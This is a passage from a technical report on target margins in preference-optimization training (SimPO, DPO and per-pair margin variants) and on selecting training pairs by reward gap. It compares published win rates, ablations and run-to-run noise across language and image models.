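In Meng and colleagues' sweep, reward accuracy kept rising with γ, so a developer who used it to choose the margin would have picked the largest one available and ended up with the wrong model. Reward accuracy measures how well the model ranks existing answers, not the quality of the answers it generates for users. Training loss is also a poor guide, because γ is part of its definition.

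A moderate fall in the likelihood of the preferred answers is not enough to reject a value of γ. In Meng and colleagues' runs, this likelihood fell as γ grew, while the answers first improved and only later degenerated. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, but leave the question open.

*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, October 2026) found the same fall in likelihood in a sweep with a different reward. Li and Xu kept SimPO's loss but replaced the average log-probability with a measure of how evenly an answer spreads its information over its tokens. They judged the outputs with Llama 3.3 70B instead of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

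| γ/β | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8% | 19.2% |
| 0.1 | 58.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.3 | 63.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| 0.7 | 60.4% | 21.9% |
| 0.9 | 62.4% | 25.8% |
| 1.1 | 59.4% | 30.9% |
| 1.3 | 59.6% | 26.4% |

Li and Xu estimate the error of a run at about ±2.5 points, so the Llama 3 results for margins from 0.3 to 0.9 are hard to tell apart. On Mistral the smallest margin did best, but they did not try zero, so a model trained without a margin might have done better still. They trained Mistral on answers written by Llama 3, which may have made those runs less stable. The ratios do not convert to nats of average log-probability because the reward measures something else, so a margin of 0.3 here is not the same target as 0.3 in SimPO.

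The Mistral run at 0.7 also shows why win rates need to be corrected for length, since the raw rate would not have revealed its failure. Between ratios of 0.1 and 0.7, the average answer grew from 1,550 to 4,229 tokens and the length-controlled win rate dropped by 12 points, but the raw win rate hardly changed (23.2% at 0.1 and 23.0% at 0.7).

The choice of judge can change which method wins a close comparison. On Llama 3 8B, SimPO scored 51.9% and Li and Xu's method 49.0% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but they scored 60.8% and 63.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. The ranking of two γ values whose scores differ by 2 or 3 points could also reverse, so every run in a sweep needs the same judge, and it is worth checking the best few values with a second one.

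### How many runs a small gain needs

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained SimPO on Mistral-Instruct with three random seeds and got a length-controlled win rate of 31.4% ± 1.4. The 1.2-point gain from γ on that model is smaller than this spread. Fan and colleagues list 30.2% for SimPO on the same model. The original score without a margin, 30.9%, lies between these two scores with a margin.

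If 1.4 points is the standard deviation between runs, a developer would need about ten runs at each setting for a difference of 1.2 points to reach two standard errors. The gain of 4.7 points on Mistral-Base is more than three times that standard deviation, so it is much less likely to be due to chance, assuming that runs on that model vary by a similar amount. One or two runs per setting are enough to detect an effect of that size.

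Scores for Llama 3 8B also vary. Meng and colleagues reported 53.7% for SimPO on data labelled by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than the one in the first SimPO experiments. Li and Xu got 51.9% with the same settings, and Fan and colleagues list 55.6%. A new method or γ should therefore be compared with a baseline from the same laboratory, trained and judged in the same way.

All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, even in the papers from 2026, so their best margins are starting points for a newer model. With a good starting model and good data, γ may matter less. Meng and colleagues noticed that the differences between methods shrank when they used ArmoRM's labels, and DPO without γ then equalled SimPO's raw win rate of 47.5%.

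### The gain beside other choices

The following table compares the effect of γ with the effects of other decisions. All figures are length-controlled win rates from Meng and colleagues, except the row on reversed labels, which combines two results from Cho and colleagues.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add γ to SimPO | Mistral-Base | 16.8% | 21.5% |
| Add γ to SimPO | Mistral-Instruct | 30.9% | 32.1% |
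| Add γ to DPO | Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 23.0% |
| Average SimPO's reward over length | Mistral-Base | 11.9% | 21.5% |
| Average SimPO's reward over length | Mistral-Instruct | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| Raise SimPO's learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.8% | 53.7% |
| Relabel the pairs with ArmoRM, for DPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| Reverse a fifth of the labels, for SimPO | Mistral-Instruct | 31.4% | 25.1% |

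SimPO gained 9.0 points from the new labels, slightly more than DPO's 7.9, but Meng and colleagues changed SimPO's β and γ at the same time. DPO's gain is the cleaner estimate of the effect of better labels because DPO has no target margin. By this estimate, relabelling the data raised the score more than γ did in its best case, and changing the learning rate moved the score three times as far, though it made mathematics performance worse.

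Careful tuning can also remove much of the difference between losses with and without γ. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) ran a grid search for SimPO, DPO and length-averaged DPO and found that the best models from each method scored within 0.05 points of one another on average. The methods differed more in their sensitivity to hyperparameters. DPO's score fell sharply from its best run to its 75th-percentile run, while the scores of SimPO and length-averaged DPO fell less. Since length-averaged DPO has no target margin, this lower sensitivity probably comes from the averaging and not from γ.

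### Setting the margin from the starting model's scores

Fan and colleagues propose replacing the sweep with a calculation. Their method, ξ-DPO, sets a target ξ for the ratio from the previous section, which is the difference between the two average log-probabilities divided by the absolute value of their sum. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it.

Before training, the developer computes this ratio for every pair with the starting model, then sets ξ to the 95th percentile (the value that 95% of pairs fall below) for low-gap data or the 99.9th percentile for high-gap data. Fan and colleagues call data low-gap if a strong reward model labelled them, since only a strong one can reliably separate answers of similar quality, and high-gap if a weaker one did. They argue that low-gap data need a milder target to avoid overfitting, while high-gap data need the strong signal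 from well-separated pairs to offset pairs that start in the wrong order.

For Llama 3 8B with ArmoRM's labels, the rule gives ξ = 0.35, which means the rejected answer's average log-probability is about 2.1 times as far below zero as the preferred answer's. The sky pair, with averages of −1.83 and −2.5 after training, has a ratio of 0.15 and would still be well short of 0.35. For the same model with the older labels, ξ is 0.90, which requires the rejected answer's average to be 19 times as far below zero. Almost no pair starts beyond that, so the loss keeps widening the gap in nearly all of them.

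The exact percentile made little difference within the recommended bands. Moving from the 95th to the 90th lowered the win rate from 57.5% to 56.4% on the low-gap Llama data, and moving from the 99.9th to the 97th lowered it from 33.2% to 32.4% on the high-gap Mistral data. Using the wrong band lowered the win rate much more. The 99.9th percentile on the low-gap data produced repetitive text and a win rate of 19.2%, and the 95th on the high-gap data produced a win rate of 29.3%.

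The rule therefore depends on putting the data in the right category, which can't be determined from the ratios alone. In Fan and colleagues' statistics for Llama 3 8B, the 95th percentile is 0.33 with the older labels and 0.35 with ArmoRM's, and the 99th is 0.60 and 0.64. These distributions are nearly identical, yet the rule sets a target of 0.90 for the older labels and 0.35 for ArmoRM's because of a judgement about the labelling model. A developer who is unsure about that judgement can train once at each percentile and compare the outputs, which still takes fewer runs than a full sweep.

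The rule also relies on a loss that stops pushing once a pair has passed ξ, because pulling such pairs back did great damage in the experiment described earlier. Fan and colleagues' loss, which keeps a small slope beyond ξ, gave a win rate of 57.5%. Ignoring those pairs completely gave 57.2%, so the slope made little difference.

Two other comparisons help show the benefit of calculating the margin. On Spider, a test in which models write database queries and a program checks the results, ξ-DPO raised accuracy from 51.0% to 69.0%. SimPO reached 68.7% with settings from its original paper, so a margin carried over from earlier work did almost as well as a calculated one. Fan and colleagues also argue that the margin is important because SimPER, a method without one, scored 24.3% on Mistral-Instruct against 33.2% for ξ-DPO. But SimPER also uses a different reward, so SimPO at γ = 0 is a closer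 control. It scored 30.9% on the same model, which suggests that the missing margin explains only a small part of SimPER's deficit.

### A constant margin for images

For image generators, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arena as Offline Reward*, compared five constant margins. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, on the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset and scored its images for the HPS v2 prompts. Their loss subtracts the margin M, multiplied by a coefficient of 0.001, from the difference in denoising error:

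loss = −log σ( β′·{ [e₀(A) − e(A)] − [e₀(B) − e(B)] − 0.001·M } )

With M = 2, the error on the preferred image has to improve by 0.002 more than the error on the rejected image before the expression in braces becomes positive. This report's target margin is γ = 0.001·β′·M, so doubling β′ with M fixed doubles γ. The CLIP column measures how well an image matches its prompt.

| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
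|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.493 | 0.3480 | −0.047 |
| Diffusion-DPO, no margin | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.664 | 0.3552 | 0.171 |
| M = 0.5 | 0.2147 | 0.2782 | 5.698 | 0.3580 | 0.373 |
| M = 1 | 0.2168 | 0.2830 | 5.822 | 0.3587 | 0.629 |
| M = 2 | 0.2174 | 0.2836 | 5.848 | 0.3602 | 0.638 |
| M = 3 | 0.2171 | 0.2833 | 5.853 | 0.3599 | 0.647 |
| M = 4 | 0.2158 | 0.2811 | 5.724 | 0.3587 | 0.572 |
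| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.785 | 0.3591 | 0.662 |

PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIP peak at M = 2, the aesthetic score and ImageReward peak at 3, and all five fall at 4. The differences between 2 and 3 are tiny and not backed by repeated runs, so the choice between them is close to arbitrary. Scores on K-Sort Eval, an automatic benchmark built to imitate human rankings, also rise and then fall, with 20.72 at M = 0.5, 21.16 at 2 and 20.95 at 4. PickScore is the least independent of these metrics because its training data came from the same source as the model's.

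The gains over Diffusion-DPO look large, but the comparison is loose because Li and colleagues mention rerunning the baselines only for a different dataset. A larger γ also acts partly like a longer run or a higher learning rate, so a fair test would also tune run length and learning rate for the version without a margin. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no margin and no rejected images, matched or beat every constant margin on HPS v2 and ImageReward, so a constant margin may have done little more here than make up for a weak baseline. Li and colleagues' own method, which estimates a separate margin for each pair of images, scored above every constant margin on all five measures.

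## Choosing a different margin for each pair

A constant γ requires the same margin for a pair that annotators could hardly separate as for one with an obvious winner. Many methods instead set a target margin for each pair, but they differ in which pairs get the larger one. In language models, the few well-controlled experiments found little or no gain from varying the margin itself. The evidence from image generators is somewhat better.

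### Margins from the strength of a preference

In the earlier calculation on disagreeing annotators, a constant γ inflated the learned margin most on contested pairs, which is a reason to vary γ by pair. Lowering γ from 3 to 0.5 only for pairs with a 55% majority reduces their best-fitting learned margin from 1.55 to 0.27. Pairs with near-unanimous labels can keep the larger γ.

Meta applied the idea in 2023 to the reward model for Llama 2. Annotators recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the Bradley-Terry loss subtracted a larger constant from the reward difference when the preference was stronger. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell extended this to DPO in 2024 as ODPO (DPO with an offset). Their loss is −log σ(m − Δ), where m is the learned margin and the offset Δ grows with the difference in quality between the two answers.

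Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), also from 2024, turns the strength of the preference into a target probability instead. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) re-implemented it for preferences graded k = 1, 2 or 3, with a target of σ(2.2k), which is 90% for a slight preference and 98.8% and 99.9% for the two stronger grades. Unlike ODPO's loss, MMPO's loss for a single label reaches its minimum at a finite value of m, here 2.2k. Above that value, the loss pushes m back down, with a weight of at most 0.10 for a slight preference and 0.001 for the strongest.

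Grades carry information about how reliable a preference label is. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people grade each pair, Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator at a time and kept the cases in which all the others chose the same answer. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their average grade was slight, and 100% of the time when it was higher. This supports a smaller margin for slight preferences, but it doesn't show that a grade of 3 should get three times the margin of a grade of 1.

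### Margins from the model's own scores

Most datasets have no grades, so several methods infer the strength of a preference from the learned margin during training. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, treat a small learned margin as a sign of an ambiguous or wrong label. Their method, γ-PO, chooses the target margins in each batch by minimising the training loss over them, with a penalty for uneven targets. Lowering a pair's target reduces the loss most when the pair is poorly separated, so the method lowers the targets of those pairs and raises the targets of well-separated ones. The target rises with the learned margin (which the paper calls the reward gap) along an S-shaped curve within a limited range.

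AlphaDPO, a 2024 method from Wu and colleagues, adjusts the margin in the same direction. It sets the target to γ + α·z, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pair's DPO-style learned margin exceeds the average.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, draw the opposite conclusion from a small learned margin. They see a pair the model has yet to learn, and argue that existing methods waste effort on pairs already in the right order. With μ and s for the mean and standard deviation of the learned margins in a batch, their target is

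β·e^g if g = μ·(μ − m)/s is positive, and 0 otherwise

The sky pair illustrates the conflict. Its learned margin was 1.33 under SimPO's reward at β = 2. Suppose the batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, AlphaDPO uses γ = 1 and α = 0.2, and a second pair has a learned margin of 3. For simplicity, suppose also that z is the same under both definitions of the reward.

| Rule | Target for the sky pair | Weight of the sky pair | Target for the second pair | Weight of the second pair |
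|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant γ = 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.12 |
| AlphaDPO | 0.87 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| AMaPO | 7.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |

The sky pair gets 3.5 times as much weight as the second pair under the constant margin, 2.7 times under AlphaDPO and 21 times under AMaPO. If the sky pair's label is right, AMaPO concentrates training on a pair the model can still learn from. If an annotator clicked on the wrong answer, AMaPO trains the model on that mistake at almost full weight.

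AMaPO's formula also has two awkward features. First, it divides pairs at the batch mean rather than by whether they are correctly ordered, and the target jumps there. In this batch, a pair just below the mean of 2 gets a target of 2 and a weight of 0.5, while a pair just above it gets a target of 0 and a weight of 0.12. Second, if the batch mean is negative, as it can be early in training without a reference model, the sign of g reverses and the better-separated pairs get the margin.

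### Margins from a reward model, a ranking or the reference model

The remaining rules use information that doesn't change as the model trains. Rho's method, MADPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the weight σ(c·h)/σ(h) instead of subtracting a margin. Here h is the pair's reward gap, as scored by a separately trained reward model, and c is a coefficient that is above 1 for hard pairs, whose gap lies below a threshold, and below 1 for easy ones.

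Suppose the reward model gives a pair a gap of h = 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% majority, and c = 4. Labels that agree with the reward model get a weight of 1.41, and labels that contradict it get 0.32. When the loss is averaged over many annotators, the best-fitting learned margin is c·h = 2, which corresponds to an 88% majority. MADPO therefore amplifies a hard pair by giving more weight to labels that match the reward model's preference. With only one label per pair, the weight changes how much the pair counts, but still no finite margin minimises the loss.

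Rho damps easy pairs much less than the formula c·h suggests. To keep training stable, it fixes the weight at 1 for labels that strongly contradict the reward model. The best-fitting margin for an easy pair then becomes ln[σ(c·h)·(1 + e^h)], which is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 below h. Even with c = 0, a gap of 8 gives a margin of 7.3.

MADPO and ODPO also conflict less than their descriptions imply. At c = 4, gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 become 2 and 6, so the stronger preference still gets the larger margin. In sensitivity tests, Rho usually set the threshold at 7, a gap at which 99.9% of annotators would agree. So if the reward model's scores are well calibrated, nearly every pair on which people disagree at all counts as hard.

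For images, Li and colleagues infer the reward gap from the generators that made the pair. Their method, ArenaPO, treats the training data as a tournament and gives each generator a rating with a mean and an uncertainty. It regards each image as a random draw from its generator's rating, then computes the expected difference in quality given that the preferred image won. With d for the difference in mean ratings (winner minus loser), s for the combined uncertainty, and φ and Φ for the normal density and cumulative distribution, the estimate is

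gap = d + s·φ(d/s)/Φ(d/s)

Suppose two generators have ratings of 28 and 24, with uncertainties of 3 and 4, so that s = 5. If the higher-rated generator's image won, the inferred gap is 5.8. If the other image won, the gap is 2.8, so ArenaPO treats an upset as a narrow win. Every win by one generator over another gets the same margin, whether the winning image was far better or barely better. The formula also uses the uncertainty about a generator's rating as the spread in quality between its images, although that uncertainty normally shrinks as comparisons accumulate and the spread does not.

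Even so, ArenaPO beat all five uniform margins in the comparison described earlier, and that comparison is a better control than most papers on varying margins provide. Li and colleagues also report a 79.0% win rate over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* uses the reference model's probabilities to set the margin for each pair. Let d₀ be the reference model's log-probability for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one. The paper proves that the optimum of reward maximisation with a KL penalty of strength β favours the preferred answer only if d₀ is greater than −(true reward difference)/β. Its remedy, constrained preference optimization, subtracts a further term Ψ from the learned margin so that the overall margin required is not negative.

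For the sky pair at β = 0.1, Ψ must be at least 2, the same minimum as for the constant γ calculated earlier. The paper also argues that DPO's updates become too weak to correct such pairs. In this example, DPO's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when A becomes as likely as B, which slows the correction but doesn't stop it. With Ψ = 2, the weight at that point is still 0.5.

Answer length complicates this rule because d₀ compares the log-probabilities of whole answers. If a preferred answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 50 both average a log-probability of −1 per token, d₀ is −150 and Ψ has to be 15. Most of that margin would compensate for the difference in length rather than for a mistaken preference in the reference model.

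### Why opposite rules can both report gains

Deng and colleagues compared AMaPO with AlphaDPO on the same models. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Model | SimPO | AlphaDPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 22.0% | 21.7% | 26.4% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 21.5% | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 44.7% | 46.6% | 46.1% |
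| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32.1% | 34.2% | 34.5% |

On the two Instruct models, opposite margin rules produced almost the same gain over SimPO, but on the other two models AMaPO did much better. The Instruct models were trained on pairs of their own answers, and the other two on a public dataset of other models' answers. Poorly separated pairs may have been more useful for training in the public dataset, but the comparison can't distinguish this from the effect of the starting model.

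In their ablation, Deng and colleagues also found that the effects of AMaPO's components depended on the model. Removing its normalisation and exponential scaling lowered the win rate of the Llama model they had fine-tuned themselves from 26.3% to 20.7%, but raised that of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 46.1% to 47.2%. Removing the rule that gives well-separated pairs a target of zero raised the Instruct model's win rate further, to 48.6%. AMaPO's central idea therefore lowered that model's win rate, though its MT-Bench score was higher with the full method.

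γ-PO's gains don't seem to come mainly from suppressing wrong labels, since its advantage over SimPO did not grow when Sun and colleagues reversed some labels at random. On Mistral-Instruct, γ-PO's average over three win rates was 2.1 points higher than SimPO's with the original labels, 1.4 points higher with 10% of the labels reversed, and 1.6 points higher with 20% reversed.

The 4.4% average improvement that Sun and colleagues report is relative. On Mistral-Instruct, for example, their 6.5% improvement over SimPO is a rise from 29.3% to 31.2%. The largest gain was on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, where γ-PO raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 33.3% to 39.0%. Label smoothing, a simpler method that assumes a fixed share of labels is wrong and treats every pair alike, produced almost the same gain on that model, reaching 38.8%. But it scored slightly below plain SimPO on the Llama and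 Mistral models.

The baselines are another reason to doubt AMaPO's lead. Deng and colleagues say that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but their SimPO and DPO scores for the two Mistral models are identical to those Meng and colleagues published in 2024. If Deng and colleagues reused these scores, AMaPO's lead also reflects any differences between the two laboratories' set-ups. AMaPO also gives roughly half the pairs in each batch a target margin of at least β, which is often larger than SimPO's γ. The two methods therefore differ in their average margin as well as in how they distribute it over pairs.

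Rho tested a third setting, in which Qwen 2.5 7B summarised Reddit posts and Gemini 3 Flash judged the summaries. MADPO's net win rate, its share of wins minus its share of losses, was 31% to 35% against DPO but only 2% to 11% against β-DPO, which adapts β to each batch. Amplifying hard pairs without damping easy ones gave a net win rate of 80% to 83% over the untrained model, compared with 42% to 45% for DPO.

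These effects are large, but β matters about as much. With β fixed at 0.1, MADPO's net win rate over the untrained model was only 39% at a maximum coefficient of 2 and 59% at 6. The win rate was still rising at 6, the largest value tested, so the best value may be higher. Rho also trained the reward model on the same pairs it later scored, which probably exaggerates the gaps. Rho acknowledges that one model family and one task can't establish a general advantage.

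### Uncertainty-normalised margins

Khorasani and colleagues combine a margin that depends on the annotator's grade with a scale q that depends on the prompt. The aim is to allow for prompts on which judgements are noisier. With the margin set to τ·k for grade k, the scale can enter the loss in two places:

- **Advantage only:** −log σ(m/q − τk)
- **Whole residual:** −log σ((m − τk)/q)

The following table is for a pair with grade 2, τ = 1 and a learned margin of 3. The threshold is the learned margin at which the expression inside σ is zero. The weight is the slope of the loss with respect to m.

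| q | Threshold, advantage only | Weight, advantage only | Threshold, whole residual | Weight, whole residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.19 |

The advantage-only version requires a wider separation for noisier prompts, which is the opposite of what varying the margin is usually meant to do. The whole-residual version keeps the threshold fixed and makes the loss less sharp around it. Dividing the whole residual by q is the same as dividing both β and γ by q, so this version varies β from prompt to prompt while keeping γ/β fixed.

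To estimate q, Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five parts and trained five auxiliary models, each on four of the parts. Each model then scored the pairs in the remaining part. A small network learned to predict q, limited to between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. Pairs with a learned margin below τk pushed q up, and pairs with a margin above it pushed q down.

Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the result may reflect difficulty or errors in the auxiliary models as well as human uncertainty. In an earlier version, they trained the network directly on annotators' disagreement. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.02 with the actual disagreement, yet the final model won 56% of comparisons with DPO on one set of 400 prompts. That gain probably did not come from an accurate estimate of uncertainty.

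#### The margin sweep

Khorasani and colleagues tested three values of τ with the whole-residual loss on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They used 224 prompts from HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset with the same kind of grades, and judged the responses with a reward model.

| τ | Win rate against DPO | 95% interval | Mean reward difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 48.2% to 60.7% | +0.64 |
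| 1.0 | 60.3% | 54.0% to 66.5% | +0.82 |
| 1.5 | 54.2% | 47.5% to 60.5% | +0.72 |

The table is weak evidence for a peak at τ = 1, because the intervals overlap widely and the mean rewards hardly differ. The intervals also cover only the choice of prompts, since each setting had a single training run. Khorasani and colleagues had fitted q at τ = 1 and did not refit it for the other two values, which favours τ = 1. Six runs at τ = 1 that differed only in learning rate and number of steps had win rates from 50.0% to 60.3%, and the table shows the best of them.

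One of the baselines gives a rough measure of the noise between runs. Khorasani and colleagues ran γ-PO with a base margin of 0.02 and a regularisation coefficient of 10, and subtracted only each pair's deviation from the base margin. That deviation cannot exceed about 0.00004 with these settings, so the baseline was effectively a second DPO run, apart from any unlisted differences in the code. It won 55.8% of comparisons with the first DPO run on the same 224 prompts, more than the runs at τ = 0.5 and 1.5 did.

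#### How much of the gain comes from the margin?

The full method uses the whole-residual loss and divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on HelpSteer3. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so they are not comparable with the scores above, which came from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | Margin | Learned scale | Length-averaged | Win rate |
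|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | No | No | 16.4% |
| γ-PO baseline (in effect DPO) | About 0 | No | No | 14.8% |
| ODPO baseline | 0.75 per grade | No | No | 17.3% |
| Fixed-margin DPO | 1 per grade | No | No | 15.7% |
| Whole residual | 1 per grade | Yes | No | 17.0% |
| Full method, constant scale | 1 per grade | No | Yes | 17.8% |
| Full method | 1 per grade | Yes | Yes | 21.6% |

The "fixed-margin" baseline uses a fixed rule to turn grades into margins, so it already gives different pairs different margins. It scored 0.7 points below DPO. The ODPO baseline, which uses the same rule with a smaller coefficient, scored 0.9 points above DPO. Both differences are smaller than the 1.6 points between DPO and its near-copy, so these results are no evidence that the margin helps on its own.

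Length averaging added 2.1 points to fixed-margin DPO, and the learned scale added another 3.8. In a direct comparison on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, the full method beat its constant-scale version 57.7% of the time. Without length averaging, the scale added only 1.3 points, although that run used a scale fitted with a smaller model's scores. Most of the 5.2-point gain over DPO therefore came from combining the scale with length averaging. The margin may still matter within that combination, because the scale is fitted against it, but Khorasani and colleagues did not test this by training the full method with τ = 0.

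### When a separate margin is worth its cost

The rules differ greatly in what they need.

| Rule | Pairs that get a larger target | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ODPO, MMPO | Those with strong preferences | Grades or reward scores |
| γ-PO | Those the model already separates well | Under 1% more training time on average, one more setting |
| AlphaDPO | Those the model already separates well | A reference model, one more setting |
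| AMaPO | Those below the batch average | Statistics for each batch |
| MADPO | Hard ones, relative to their reward gap | A reward model, four more settings |
| ArenaPO | Wins by higher-rated generators | A record of which generator made each image |
| Constrained preference optimization | Those the reference model ranks wrongly | One extra term in the loss |
| Uncertainty-normalised margins | Those with strong preferences | Grades and five auxiliary models |

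Training the auxiliary models takes by far the most compute. For the 8B model, it took 1,133 training steps, compared with 150 for the final model. The same compute would allow seven more DPO runs, enough to tune the learning rate or measure the noise between seeds. Those runs are a better first use of the compute because they improve every later comparison.

If the dataset already has grades, or records which generator made each image, a varying margin takes almost no extra work to try. Two control runs show whether it caused any improvement. One uses a constant margin equal to the average of the varying ones. The other shuffles the margins among the pairs, which preserves their distribution but removes their connection to particular pairs. If the shuffled run does as well as the varying-margin run, the developer can drop the rule for setting margins and keep the constant.

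Without grades, it helps to read a hundred or so of the pairs with the lowest learned margins before choosing a direction. If most of the labels look right, a rule such as AMaPO's is a plausible choice. If many look wrong, γ-PO or AlphaDPO would limit the damage, but relabelling the data corrects the errors themselves. Relabelling raised DPO's win rate by 7.9 points in Meng and colleagues' experiments, a larger gain than any of the γ-PO, AlphaDPO or AMaPO results above show over a tuned baseline.

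## Choosing training pairs by the size of their reward gap

A developer can choose training pairs by their reward gap, as measured by an outside scorer, instead of giving each pair its own margin in the loss. In most experiments, training on pairs with a clear gap produces a better model than training on near-ties. But the widest possible gap is often not the best, partly because the very worst outputs make poor rejected examples.

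### Why a large gap should help

The reward gap doesn't appear in the DPO loss, so at the first step every pair has the same weight, however much better the preferred answer is. The gap still matters because it affects how often the label is right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators reverse 38% of the labels on pairs with a gap of 0.5, but only 5% on pairs with a gap of 3. Reversed labels cancel correct ones, so pairs with small gaps give a weaker overall signal.

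Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, work this out for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Random label errors shrink the fitted weights towards zero, and selecting pairs with large gaps enlarges them again. This happens partly because fewer of the selected labels are reversed, and partly because the pairs with the largest measured gaps tend to be those where measurement error favoured the preferred answer. The second effect is a form of margin inflation. Deng, Zhong and colleagues expect it to offset the shrinkage, but warn that if the selected pairs are all separable, the weights keep growing unless regularisation or early stopping limits them.

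### Tests of the largest gaps

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt, giving six pairs, and scored the images with ImageReward. In separate runs, they trained with DPO on all six pairs, only the pair with the largest reward gap, and only the pair with the smallest. Training on the largest-gap pair gave the fastest improvement and the best final result, training on the smallest-gap pair gave slow improvement, and training on all six pairs fell in between.

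Their example shows why using every pair can hurt training. If images A, B, C and D score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, three of the six pairs have gaps of at least 0.8, but the other three have gaps of 0.05 or less, which may be noise. The test assumes that ImageReward's scores match human preferences, although ImageReward agreed with people on only 61% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs in the comparison of scorers above.

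A developer can also keep every image and use the scores as weights. Chen and colleagues weight each image by its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example, B, C and D get similar negative weights, so their order hardly matters, while A gets a positive weight about three times as large as each of theirs. This method outperformed DPO on the largest-gap pairs.

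For text, Deng, Zhong and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs from each of three labelled datasets and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them with DPO. They ranked the pairs either by the reward gap from a Skywork reward model or by the learned margin of a small model already trained on 2,000 random pairs. Both measures are negative when the model scores the response labelled as worse above the one labelled as better. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4.

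| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative reward gap | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest learned margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Most negative learned margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both scorers combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
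| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with a gap near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, and pairs with a strongly negative gap did much worse. But pairs with the largest reward gaps did slightly worse than random pairs on dialogue, and pairs with the largest learned margins did much worse than random pairs on summaries. The two scorers' rankings correlate only weakly, so each can be used to identify some of the other's mistakes.

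To combine them, Deng, Zhong and colleagues convert each scorer's number into a probability p that the label is right, then compute

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5. A pair therefore ranks highly only if neither scorer gives strong evidence against its label.

They also trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on two datasets, keeping 6,000 pairs, or 10% of the data. Choosing pairs by the combined rule beat training on all pairs by 1.4 to 4.1 points of length-controlled win rate. Choosing the pairs with the largest reward gaps beat training on all pairs in only two of the four set-ups. Training on a random tenth did worse than training on all pairs every time, so the shorter training run doesn't explain the gains.

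The benefit varied widely between models. The same rule raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.0% to 26.0% on Mistral 7B and from 39.7% to 46.2% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% on Qwen 2.5 14B, the largest model, where selection mainly saved computation.

### Pairing the best answer with the worst

Developers often build pairs from the model's own answers. They sample N answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. Raising N widens the reward gap, so varying N directly tests whether wider gaps are better.

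In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the test on Llama 3 8B Instruct with ArmoRM as the scorer. The middle column below is this report's calculation of the average gap in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Answers per prompt | Expected gap between best and worst | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
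| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

To find out which answers were responsible, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. They then built pairs from answers at chosen points in that distribution. These are the length-controlled win rates with 400 answers per prompt:

| Rejected answer | Preferred answer: best of 400 | Preferred answer: nearest μ + 2σ |
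|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Nearest μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Nearest μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
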